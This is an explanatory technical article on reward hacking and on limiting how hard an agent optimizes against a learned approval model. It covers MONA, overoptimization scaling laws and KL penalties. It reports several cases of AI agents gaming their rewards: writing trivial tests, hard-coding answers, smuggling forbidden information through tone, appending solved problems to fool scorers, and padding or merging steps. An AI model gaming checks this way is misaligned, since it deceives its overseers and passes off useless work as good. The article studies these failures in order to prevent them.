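# Limiting how hard an agent optimizes each step against a learned approval model

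## How an agent rewarded step by step can still fool its approver

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by scoring its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action its probability in a given situation. A *step* is one action, and it ends when a reward or a response from the environment comes back. A language model that writes forty lines of code before any of it runs has taken one step, even though the code may contain hundreds of tokens, the word fragments in which such models write.

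Rewards rarely match exactly what the designer wanted, and agents often earn them in ways the designer would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. One remedy is to shorten the agent's horizon and reward each action only by an overseer's immediate approval, so that training gives the agent no reason to set up an undeserved reward for later. The agent can still learn a single action that looks good to the overseer but is bad. This danger grows when the overseer is a learned model, because strong optimization will lead the agent to exploit the model's errors. Designers can respond by limiting how strongly the agent optimizes the approval score.

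### Approval for one step at a time

A group at Google DeepMind gave the short-horizon idea a precise form. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes the reward now plus everything the agent can expect afterwards:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

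Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Because of the sum, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. MONA drops the sum and puts a second reward in its place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big[\,r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward from the environment, and $r^{A}$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much this action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because only this step's reward reinforces this step's action. The agent can still learn to make a sensible first move in a long task, because the overseer approves of such moves. Training a chatbot on human ratings is already close to this scheme, since it typically optimizes one response at a time.

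Farquhar and colleagues analyse the difference with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to maximize. An agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that quantity, to a utility node. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility node, so a path runs from today's action through tomorrow's situation to tomorrow's reward, and the agent has an incentive to control both the situation and the reward. Under MONA, the action affects the future just as much, but those paths no longer end in a utility node. Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that a MONA agent therefore has a control incentive over only the situation its action immediately affects and the two rewards for this step, $r^{I}_i$ and $r^{A}_i$.

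The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for its current step. As the paper acknowledges, it gains if it can make a human rater think an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. The theorem also concerns the agent's incentives and doesn't guarantee its behaviour. An agent might find a multi-step trick by luck, or have learned a tendency toward one in earlier training.

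The overseer also must not base approval on an action's actual outcome. In an experiment with simulated loan applications, the agent first summarized an application and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, which predicted the right loan decision. When the researchers computed approval by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and multi-step reward hacking returned. Approval therefore has to be a prediction of how useful the action will be, and that prediction can be wrong.

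### A coding agent that hard-codes the answers

The clearest example of a single-step failure comes from the paper's coding task, which has two steps. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return. A frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, under instructions that left out how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote the program. Its reward for that was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed. (The researchers also told the agent that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve, which makes this a demonstration and hardly a realistic way to build a coding assistant.)

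An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate tests that it never saw. MONA used the same rewards but did not pass credit from the program-writing step back to the test-writing step. The agent trained this way wrote better programs, although its measured reward was lower.

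That protects the tests, but it doesn't help at the second step, where the agent can already see them. The agent can write a program that checks for each test's input and returns the expected output. Such a program passes every test but may fail on all other inputs. This is an *exploit*, a single action that scores highly but that the designer would reject. The score at this step came from running the tests rather than from a learned model, but a learned model can be exploited in the same way.

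David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that the exploit did sometimes occur, for some reason more often under ordinary reinforcement learning than under MONA. He said the team used a length penalty to prevent it. The penalty subtracted 0.002 of reward for each character of code, or between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical answers, a large deduction from the reward of 1 for passing every test. Hard-coding special cases makes code longer, so it increased the penalty.

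The length penalty was meant to prevent one exploit, but Farquhar and colleagues think it probably strengthened another. In the sorting problem, the ordinary agent tended to write the useless `return A`, which is shorter than `return sorted(A)`.

MONA's proponents argue that single-step exploits are at least easier to catch. Lindner argues that an agent has fewer ways to trick an overseer in one step than in ten, and that ten steps can carry it into situations the overseer doesn't understand at all. This comparison seems right if designers keep each step small enough to judge accurately, but it gives no estimate of how many exploits remain. A well-known exploit can also persist for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) still lists hard-coded test solutions among the ways modern agents often cheat.

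### When the approver is a learned model

Training requires scores for far more actions than people can review. These scores usually come from an *approval model*, which is trained to score a single step as the overseer would, including how useful the step is expected to be later. Research on reasoning and software agents uses similar models, called process reward models.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained web-browsing agents this way in *PRO-CUA*. The agent proposes several actions for each recorded screen, and the browser executes none of them. A second model looks at the screenshot, with the proposed action's target marked, and returns 1 if it judges that the action would advance the task and 0 if not. In a controlled comparison on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, this training raised the success rate from 27.5 to 36.6 percent. Rewarding only exact matches with a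 known good action gave 34.7 percent. The researchers chose to score unexecuted actions largely to avoid slow browser sessions, but the design happens to meet MONA's condition because the second model never sees what an action led to.

He and colleagues argue that training tolerates an imperfect scorer because each update pools rewards from many screens and actions. They have some evidence for this, since a lenient scorer that approved more than 70 percent of actions and a strict one that approved about half produced agents of nearly equal skill. But uniform leniency is easy to tolerate because their algorithm compares actions at the same screen, so a bonus for all of them cancels out. A scorer that reliably overrates one kind of action pushes the policy toward that kind at every update, and pooling makes the push steadier.

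Learned scorers do make such errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a process reward model may reward steps that look plausible over steps that are valid, so the policy learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *ScalePRM* (2025) documents a cruder case in mathematics. After failing to solve the assigned problem, the policy appended a different, already solved problem, and the reward model scored the response as a whole and gave it the full reward of 1.0.

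Little is known about how MONA performs with a learned approver. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval signal with trained classifiers in a small grid game from the MONA paper, where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under exact approval. Heath concedes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and these pilot runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones.

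### Why hard optimization finds the errors

An approval model learns mostly from examples of what the agent already does. The *reference policy* is the agent's policy before approval training begins. The training data contain plenty of similar cases to constrain the scores of actions this policy takes often, but the scores of actions it almost never takes are extrapolations. Human approvers have a similar weakness. Lindner remarked to Filan that people may find it harder to judge things far from what they would do themselves.

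Inaccurate scores for rare actions would do little harm if the agent kept acting as before, because it would rarely take those actions. But an agent that maximizes the score favors actions the model overrates. Suppose a thousand actions are equally good and their scores differ only by error. The top-scoring action is then the one the model overrates most. The agent never chooses the underrated actions, so the errors don't average out. In practice, true quality also varies, and a high score is still some evidence that an action is good. But the model's errors are widest for rare actions, so these are more likely than common ones to be overrated enough to rank first.

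*Optimization pressure* is the strength with which training or selection favours high-approval actions over what the reference policy would do. A small invented example makes its effect easy to calculate. At one step, the agent has four possible actions:

| Action | Probability under the reference policy | Approval | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.400 | 1 | 1 |
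| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 4 | −10 |

*True value* is how good an action is by the designer's own standard, which approval only estimates. The reference policy has a mean true value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.099 × 2 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.588 and a mean approval of 0.602. The approval model therefore overestimates true value by only 0.014 on average, and a designer who checked it against ordinary behaviour would be satisfied with it. A sample of 1,000 actions contains one exploit on average, and about 37 percent of such samples contain none.

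An agent that fully maximizes approval picks the exploit every time, so its mean approval is 4 and its mean true value is −10. Only the policy differs between the two cases; the approval model is the same.

### Two measures of departure from the reference policy

To limit the pressure, a designer needs some way of saying how far a new policy has moved. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, with the average taken under the new policy:

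$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

Divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A policy identical to the reference policy has a divergence of zero. One that always picks the good action has a divergence of ln(1/0.099), or 2.31 nats, and one that always picks the exploit has a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or 6.91 nats. A policy that concentrates on one action has a larger divergence if the reference policy rarely picks that action.

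A *probability ratio cap* is stricter. It is the largest factor $c$ by which any action may become more likely than it was under the reference policy:

$$\pi(a)\le c\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\quad\text{for every action }a$$

With a cap of 10, the exploit's probability can rise from 0.001 to at most 0.01, so the exploit can lower the mean true value by at most 0.1. The agent would need a cap of 1,000 to choose the exploit every time.

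A cap of $c$ keeps the KL divergence at or below ln $c$, because an average of log-ratios cannot exceed the largest one. But a small KL divergence can still allow a large increase in one action's probability. For example, a policy that raises the exploit's probability to 0.05 and shrinks those of the other three actions in proportion has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, far less than that of always choosing the good action, yet it makes the exploit 50 times more likely. Mean approval rises from 0.602 to 0.769, while mean true value falls from 0.588 to 0.069. This pattern is called *overoptimization*, and researchers have also measured it in language models.

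Four methods limit how hard an agent optimizes against the approval model, all by keeping its policy near ordinary behaviour. A KL penalty reduces the approval that training maximizes by a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. Quantilization samples from the top fraction $q$ of the reference policy's actions, ranked by approval, instead of taking the single best. Best-of-n selection draws $n$ actions from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest approval, so capping $n$ limits how rare an action the agent is likely to find. Early stopping ends training before the policy has moved far enough to make exploits common. Farquhar and colleagues object that distance from ordinary behaviour has no direct connection to danger.

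## Measuring when approval and true value part

A designer who adopts one of these limits has to make it loose enough for the agent to improve meaningfully on the reference policy, but tight enough to keep the agent from finding exploits. The best setting depends on how much optimization it takes before a particular model's predicted approval diverges from true value, and the designer has to measure that.

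To measure when approval and true value diverge, the designer needs a *trusted evaluation*, which is a slower, more reliable judgement of true value, such as an expert's review or a set of hidden tests. The designer uses it to check the agent but never to train it. The designer picks a set of situations and samples actions at several levels of optimization pressure. These levels correspond to copies of the policy saved at successive points in training for reinforcement learning, or to values of n for best-of-n selection. The approval model and the trusted evaluation score the same actions. The designer averages each set of scores at each level, subtracts the reference policy's average so that both curves start at zero, and plots them against KL divergence from the reference policy.

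To estimate a trained policy's divergence, the designer samples its actions and averages the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, adding up the contributions of all the tokens in an action. Best-of-n selection has a standard formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Taking the best of 16 candidates costs 1.84 nats, and taking the best of 1,000 costs 5.91. One large pool of scored actions is enough for every smaller n. If the pool holds $N$ actions, ranked by approval from 1 (lowest) to $N$, the chance that action $i$ wins a random draw of $n$ is

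$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

because the other $n-1$ actions must all rank below it. Weighting the trusted scores by these chances gives the average true value at that n.

Both curves usually rise at first. The trusted curve then flattens while approval keeps climbing, and beyond some divergence true value falls, which is overoptimization. The gap that opens before the fall does no harm by itself, since the agent is still improving, but a designer who sees only the approval curve can't tell when the fall begins.

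### A synthetic judge and two fitted curves

Drawing such a plot accurately with human judges takes a great many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this with a synthetic setup in which a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. The gold model compared pairs of a language model's responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. Each proxy served as an approval model. The gold model also served as the trusted evaluation, since it could score any number of responses without further human judgements. The researchers then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

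They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gain in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast true value rises, and $\beta$ determines how strongly further optimization lowers it.

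The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha-2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, $\alpha/2\beta$, as the maximum score.) In an invented example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 candidates, and the gain there is 1. The curve is symmetric around its peak, so distances of 1 and 3, which correspond to about 6 and 22,000 candidates, both give a gain of 0.75. Generating 22,000 candidates would therefore produce a higher approval score than generating six, but no more true value.

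The reinforcement-learning curve has slope $\alpha-\beta-\beta\ln d$ and peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the peak is at $d=2.72$, or 7.4 nats, and the gain is 1.36. The gain then declines slowly, reaching zero at 54.6 nats. The peak's position is very sensitive to the constants because it depends exponentially on their ratio. If $\beta$ were 0.4, the peak would be at 20.1 nats. An estimate of the peak from early training data could therefore be far off.

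Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten candidates, which the gold model rated well. With a hundred candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. A designer who checked only a handful of situations could easily misjudge whether the gold score peaks.

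Better proxies delayed the decline, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger policy did not make the decline start earlier. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the researchers tried only those two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to reach its peak gold score and to pass it, so a KL limit read off one method's plot does not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

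### Why true value falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the approval model would not be enough to produce the decline. Suppose approval is true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of approval brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true value. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in approval is real. The designer gets less than the approval score suggests, but true value keeps rising and there is no reason to stop.

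Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar responses, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does the same. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Because such errors are systematic, the policy can keep exploiting them.

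The synthetic design leaves out any difference between the judge's preferences and what people want. If the trusted evaluation is flawed, a plot against it will show where the approval model diverges from that evaluation, which may be later than where it diverges from true value. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

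The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons. They used GPT-4 as the trusted evaluation, comparing the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, GPT-4 judged their summaries more favorably at first and then less favorably. The reinforcement-learning formula above fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The evidence is therefore good for a rise followed by a decline but weaker for any particular formula, and extrapolating far beyond the measured range is risky.

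### How much divergence the training data can support

An approval model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues generally found this, but could not fit a clean law to the relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxy models barely beat chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

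Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law that covers both data and divergence. With $M$ training comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gain in true value that a policy can achieve grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

Their derivation assumes that the true values of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a budget of $K$ nats can do about as well as someone who picks the best of $e^K$ random responses, and the best of that many normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above the average. But picking the best requires information about the candidates. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and about every other response the data reveal nothing, so its expected value is just the average. If a fraction $p$ of the responses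 is relevant to the current prompt, the policy has at most about $2pM$ candidates that it can tell apart. Combining the two limits gives the theorem:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p=1$, the data limit the ceiling to 4.17σ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, so a hundred times more data raises it by only 24 percent.

Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the useful data, further divergence cannot raise this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise designers to increase the budget in step with $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. On this rule, a tenfold increase in data justifies only 2.3 more nats. The rule doesn't give the budget's exact size, because nobody knows $p$ for a real task and because the paper's guarantee of what a policy can achieve contains $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$, about half as large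 as the term in the ceiling. For 300,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the useful budget could end nearer 6.7 nats or nearer 13.3.

The theorem implies that true value stops rising beyond this point, but not that it falls. The policy that achieves the guarantee uses an ideal approval model, which scores each response by its expected true value given the data. An ideal model gives unfamiliar responses an average score, so a larger budget never lowers the true value achieved by a policy that maximizes its scores. Real approval models extrapolate and can score an unfamiliar response far above average. With such a model, raising the budget beyond $\log M$ can add little true value and may reduce it.

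The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy could reach. They did this for best-of-n selection and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same responses by approval.

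The proposed law, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, accounted for 97.0 to 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, and for 94.7 to 96.3 percent when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the preference labels. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n selection, the law accounted for 99.2 percent, a straight line in $\log M$ for 99.0 percent, and a straight line in $M$ for only 57 percent. With noisy labels, the line in $\log M$ fit that proxy slightly better than the law did. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the benefit of data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

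They also did not test the budget rule directly. The largest n was 8,192, or about 8 nats, while the logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6. Unless $p$ is well below 1, the search stopped short of the budget that the rule recommends for the larger data sets.

### What happened when policies trained on step scores

These studies gave each response a single score. A process reward model instead scores each step in a chain of reasoning, and researchers then have to combine the scores into a training signal. Some of the failures they have seen come from how they combined the scores, and those failures should disappear under myopic optimization.

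Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained language models on mathematics problems with a process reward model that scored each paragraph. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds the scores of later paragraphs to each paragraph's own, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average benchmark score had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. The model had learned to write paragraphs of planning, which received high scores, without going on to solve the problem. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the lowest score in the solution, and training with it stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Myopic optimization would also remove the sum, but planning would still score higher than attempts at a solution. If the agent can choose between the two at a given step of the solution, it could still learn to keep planning.

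Averaging caused a different problem in *ScalePRM*. One of its reward formulas gave 60 percent of the weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40 percent to the share of steps the scorer marked correct. A solution with one wrong step out of four earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 from the second part. If the agent adds 16 trivial but correct steps without fixing the mistake, it earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. During training, the agent learned to break simple arithmetic into more and more steps. It used 19 steps on one problem at training step 80 and 39 on the same problem at training step 270.

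Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution then earned 0.1, while a solution written as a single step could earn 1, so the agent put everything into one step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behavior after they began subtracting an average step score at every step, which penalized longer chains. Their agent stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps.

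Myopic optimization does not sum or average rewards across steps, so the agent cannot gain by changing the number of steps. But giant steps would remain a concern if the agent could still decide where its steps end. The scorer in *ScalePRM* usually marked the opening part of a giant step as correct, which was enough to earn the reward. Designers can take this choice away from the agent by ending each step at a fixed event, such as a tool call.

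### Exploits that remain within one step

The already solved problem appended to responses in *ScalePRM* to fool the scorer is an exploit of this kind. The scorer gave one verdict on the whole response, so the response was one step, and no change in how credit flows between steps would have prevented the exploit. The scorers that judged individual steps before giving their verdict were fooled fastest. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on mathematics tests fell almost to zero. Formatting rules that allowed one final answer and nothing after it stopped the exploit. With those rules, the model trained with the best scorer averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for the model trained by checking against the correct answers.

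In PURE's most common failure, the model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing, and the process reward model gave it a high score. The reward model processes only the problem and the text so far, so its score can't reflect whether a solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues also recorded whether the final answers were correct, but did not use this check in training. At training step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose. Their chart shows approval and trusted evaluation against training steps instead of KL divergence, and a designer could use it to decide when to stop training. Every run that relied only on the process reward model eventually ended in reward hacking. Training was still useful before then, as the best saved model averaged 49.3 across five benchmarks, compared with 48.3 for a model trained only on checked answers.

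One PURE run collapsed at training step 365 for a different reason. It combined an answer checker with process rewards at double their usual strength. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive responses began to pass the checker because their final answers were right. Rewards and accuracy crashed within five updates. When the researchers marked repetitive responses as wrong, the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that their repetition detector missed. The problem began with the checker, which assessed only the final answer, and the process reward model did not detect the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. Neither summing the step scores nor an exploit of the process reward model alone caused the collapse.

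### From whole responses to single steps

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, each response is a single step, with one score and no later reward. Myopic optimization against an approval model poses the same problem at every step of a longer task. True value should therefore rise and then fall here too, but we can't predict from the published results where it will peak for a particular approval model. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor *ScalePRM* plotted their results against KL divergence.

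A designer also has to specify whether a KL budget applies to each step or to the whole task, since divergence adds up across steps. A policy that is 0.5 nats from the reference policy at each of 20 steps is 10 nats away over the task. Longer tasks are also more likely to contain an exploit. If 1 percent of steps contain one, and exploits occur independently, a task of 50 steps has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one. The average true value per step may therefore look acceptable on the plot even when exploits spoil many tasks.

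Studies of whole responses use a fixed set of prompts, but an agent's early actions change the situations it meets later. Even a policy that stays close to the reference policy in every situation can gradually reach situations where the approval model has little training data. The designer should therefore plot results both for a fixed set of situations and for those the new policy reaches on its own.

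The trusted evaluation is harder to build for a step than for a finished response, because approval includes a prediction of how useful the action will be later. One option is to have the reference policy finish the task several times after each sampled action and score the results. Farquhar and colleagues showed why such outcomes must not feed into the approval that trains the agent, but using them only to evaluate that approval doesn't reward the agent for influencing them. However, the scores depend on which policy finishes the task, so a good action will score poorly if that policy can't follow it up.

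## Penalizing departure from a reference policy

Once a designer can measure how far a policy has moved from ordinary behaviour, the most direct way to limit the movement is to charge for it during training. A KL penalty does this. Write $A(a)$ for the approval of action $a$ in the current situation. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes expected approval minus a multiple of the divergence:

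$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,A(a)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of approval points subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. A very large $\beta$ keeps the agent at the reference policy. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent only maximizes approval and picks the exploit every time.

### The policy that the penalty favours

This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds the term $\lambda(\sum_a\pi(a)-1)$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

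$$A(a)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{A(b)/\beta}$$

The resulting policy weights each action by its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its approval. One more point of approval multiplies an action's odds relative to any other action by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 1.65 at β = 2 and 7.39 at β = 0.5. An action that the reference policy never takes still has zero probability, however high its approval.

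For the four invented actions introduced earlier (poor, fair, good and the exploit, with approvals of 0, 1, 2 and 4), the formula gives these results:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of the exploit | Mean approval | Mean true value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.023 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.252 | 2.17 | −1.35 |

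Approval rises with each row of the table. True value peaks at about 0.86 near β = 1.15, and by β = 0.73 it is already below that of the reference policy. A good setting can be quite close to a disastrous one because halving β squares every multiplier. The exploit's multiplier goes from 7.4 to 55 to 2,981 (before dividing by $Z$), and the last of these is large enough to offset a reference probability of one in a thousand.

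The formula is this simple because training is myopic. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the multi-step version, where the exponent contains the reward for this step plus the best penalized return obtainable from the next situation. That second term is a value function, which training has to estimate, and errors in the estimate enter the exponent too. A myopic agent's optimum has no such term and depends only on the approval scores and reference probabilities at the current step.

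Some approval models return only 0 or 1, like the one that scored the web-browsing agent's actions in *PRO-CUA*. Every approved action then gets the same multiplier, so approved actions keep their relative proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that as β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference policy with disapproved actions filtered out. If exploits make up 1% of approved actions under the reference policy, they still make up 1% at the optimum. With no penalty, every mix of approved actions scores equally well, including one made up entirely of exploits.

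### Computing the penalty for a step of many tokens

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole step is the product of these. The log-ratio for a step is therefore a sum over its tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(x_t\mid s,x_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t\mid s,x_{<t})}$$

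Summing a sampled action's log-ratio over its tokens takes one extra pass of the frozen reference model over those tokens. The training code then subtracts β times this sum from the step's approval and uses the result as the reward. It doesn't need to sum over all possible actions, because the log-ratio of one sampled action is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) computes the reward this way for whole responses in its runs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

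A single log-ratio is negative whenever training has made the sampled action less likely, and estimates from a few samples are noisy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt, instead estimates the KL divergence by computing $r-\ln r-1$ for each token, where $r$ is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. This quantity is never negative, and it still averages to the KL divergence because $r$ averages to 1 under the current policy. If training raises the probability of one of two possible tokens from 0.5 to 0.9, the two log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, and the two GRPO values are 0.14 and 2.39. Weighted by the current policy's probabilities, both pairs average to 0.37 nats.

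The penalty's effect also depends on where the code puts the estimate. GRPO normally subtracts the estimate from the objective, not the reward, and differentiates it directly. For a one-token action sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of the GRPO estimator is that of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies swapped. The swapped divergence is an average under the reference policy, so it mainly penalizes the agent for abandoning ordinary actions and gives little weight to a rare action that has become common. Raising the exploit's probability to 0.43 and shrinking the other actions in proportion gives a divergence of 2.29 nats in the usual direction but only 0.55 in the swapped one. A designer who wants the optimum derived above should put the penalty in the reward.

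Steps also differ in length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) writes GRPO's penalty as an average over tokens, dividing the summed log-ratios by response length. An exploit that adds 6.91 nats to the sum then adds 0.69 to the average in a ten-token step and 0.007 in a thousand-token step, so the agent can dilute the penalty by padding the exploit with text that the reference policy would have written anyway. Summing over the step prevents this. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) likewise advise practitioners to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token.

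Even a penalty summed over tokens can stay small when a few tokens decide the outcome. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training in which a model earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. Changing the reasoning adds a penalty at many tokens, while changing only the final answer adds it at a few. The penalized objective therefore favours converging on one final answer and leaving the reasoning almost unchanged. An agent that writes a page of deliberation before a short command could likewise change little except the command.

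The designer can keep β fixed or let a controller adjust it. A fixed β limits how far the agent can move from the reference policy, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves for training with an automatic checker. If training follows the gradient exactly, the penalized objective never falls, so β times the increase in divergence cannot exceed the increase in the score. For scores between 0 and 1, an agent that starts at the reference policy with an average score of 0.4 can move at most 0.6/β nats away, which is 6 nats at β = 0.1 and 60 at β = 0.01. The bound doesn't guarantee that the actions the checker accepts are correct.

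Cohen and colleagues could not find a fixed penalty that worked in their experiment. When the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. A controller avoids some of this problem by raising β when measured divergence is above a target and lowering it when divergence is below. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this kind of adjustment as common. Cohen and colleagues went further by building a policy network that takes a KL budget as an input and cannot exceed it, and they raised the budget gradually during training.

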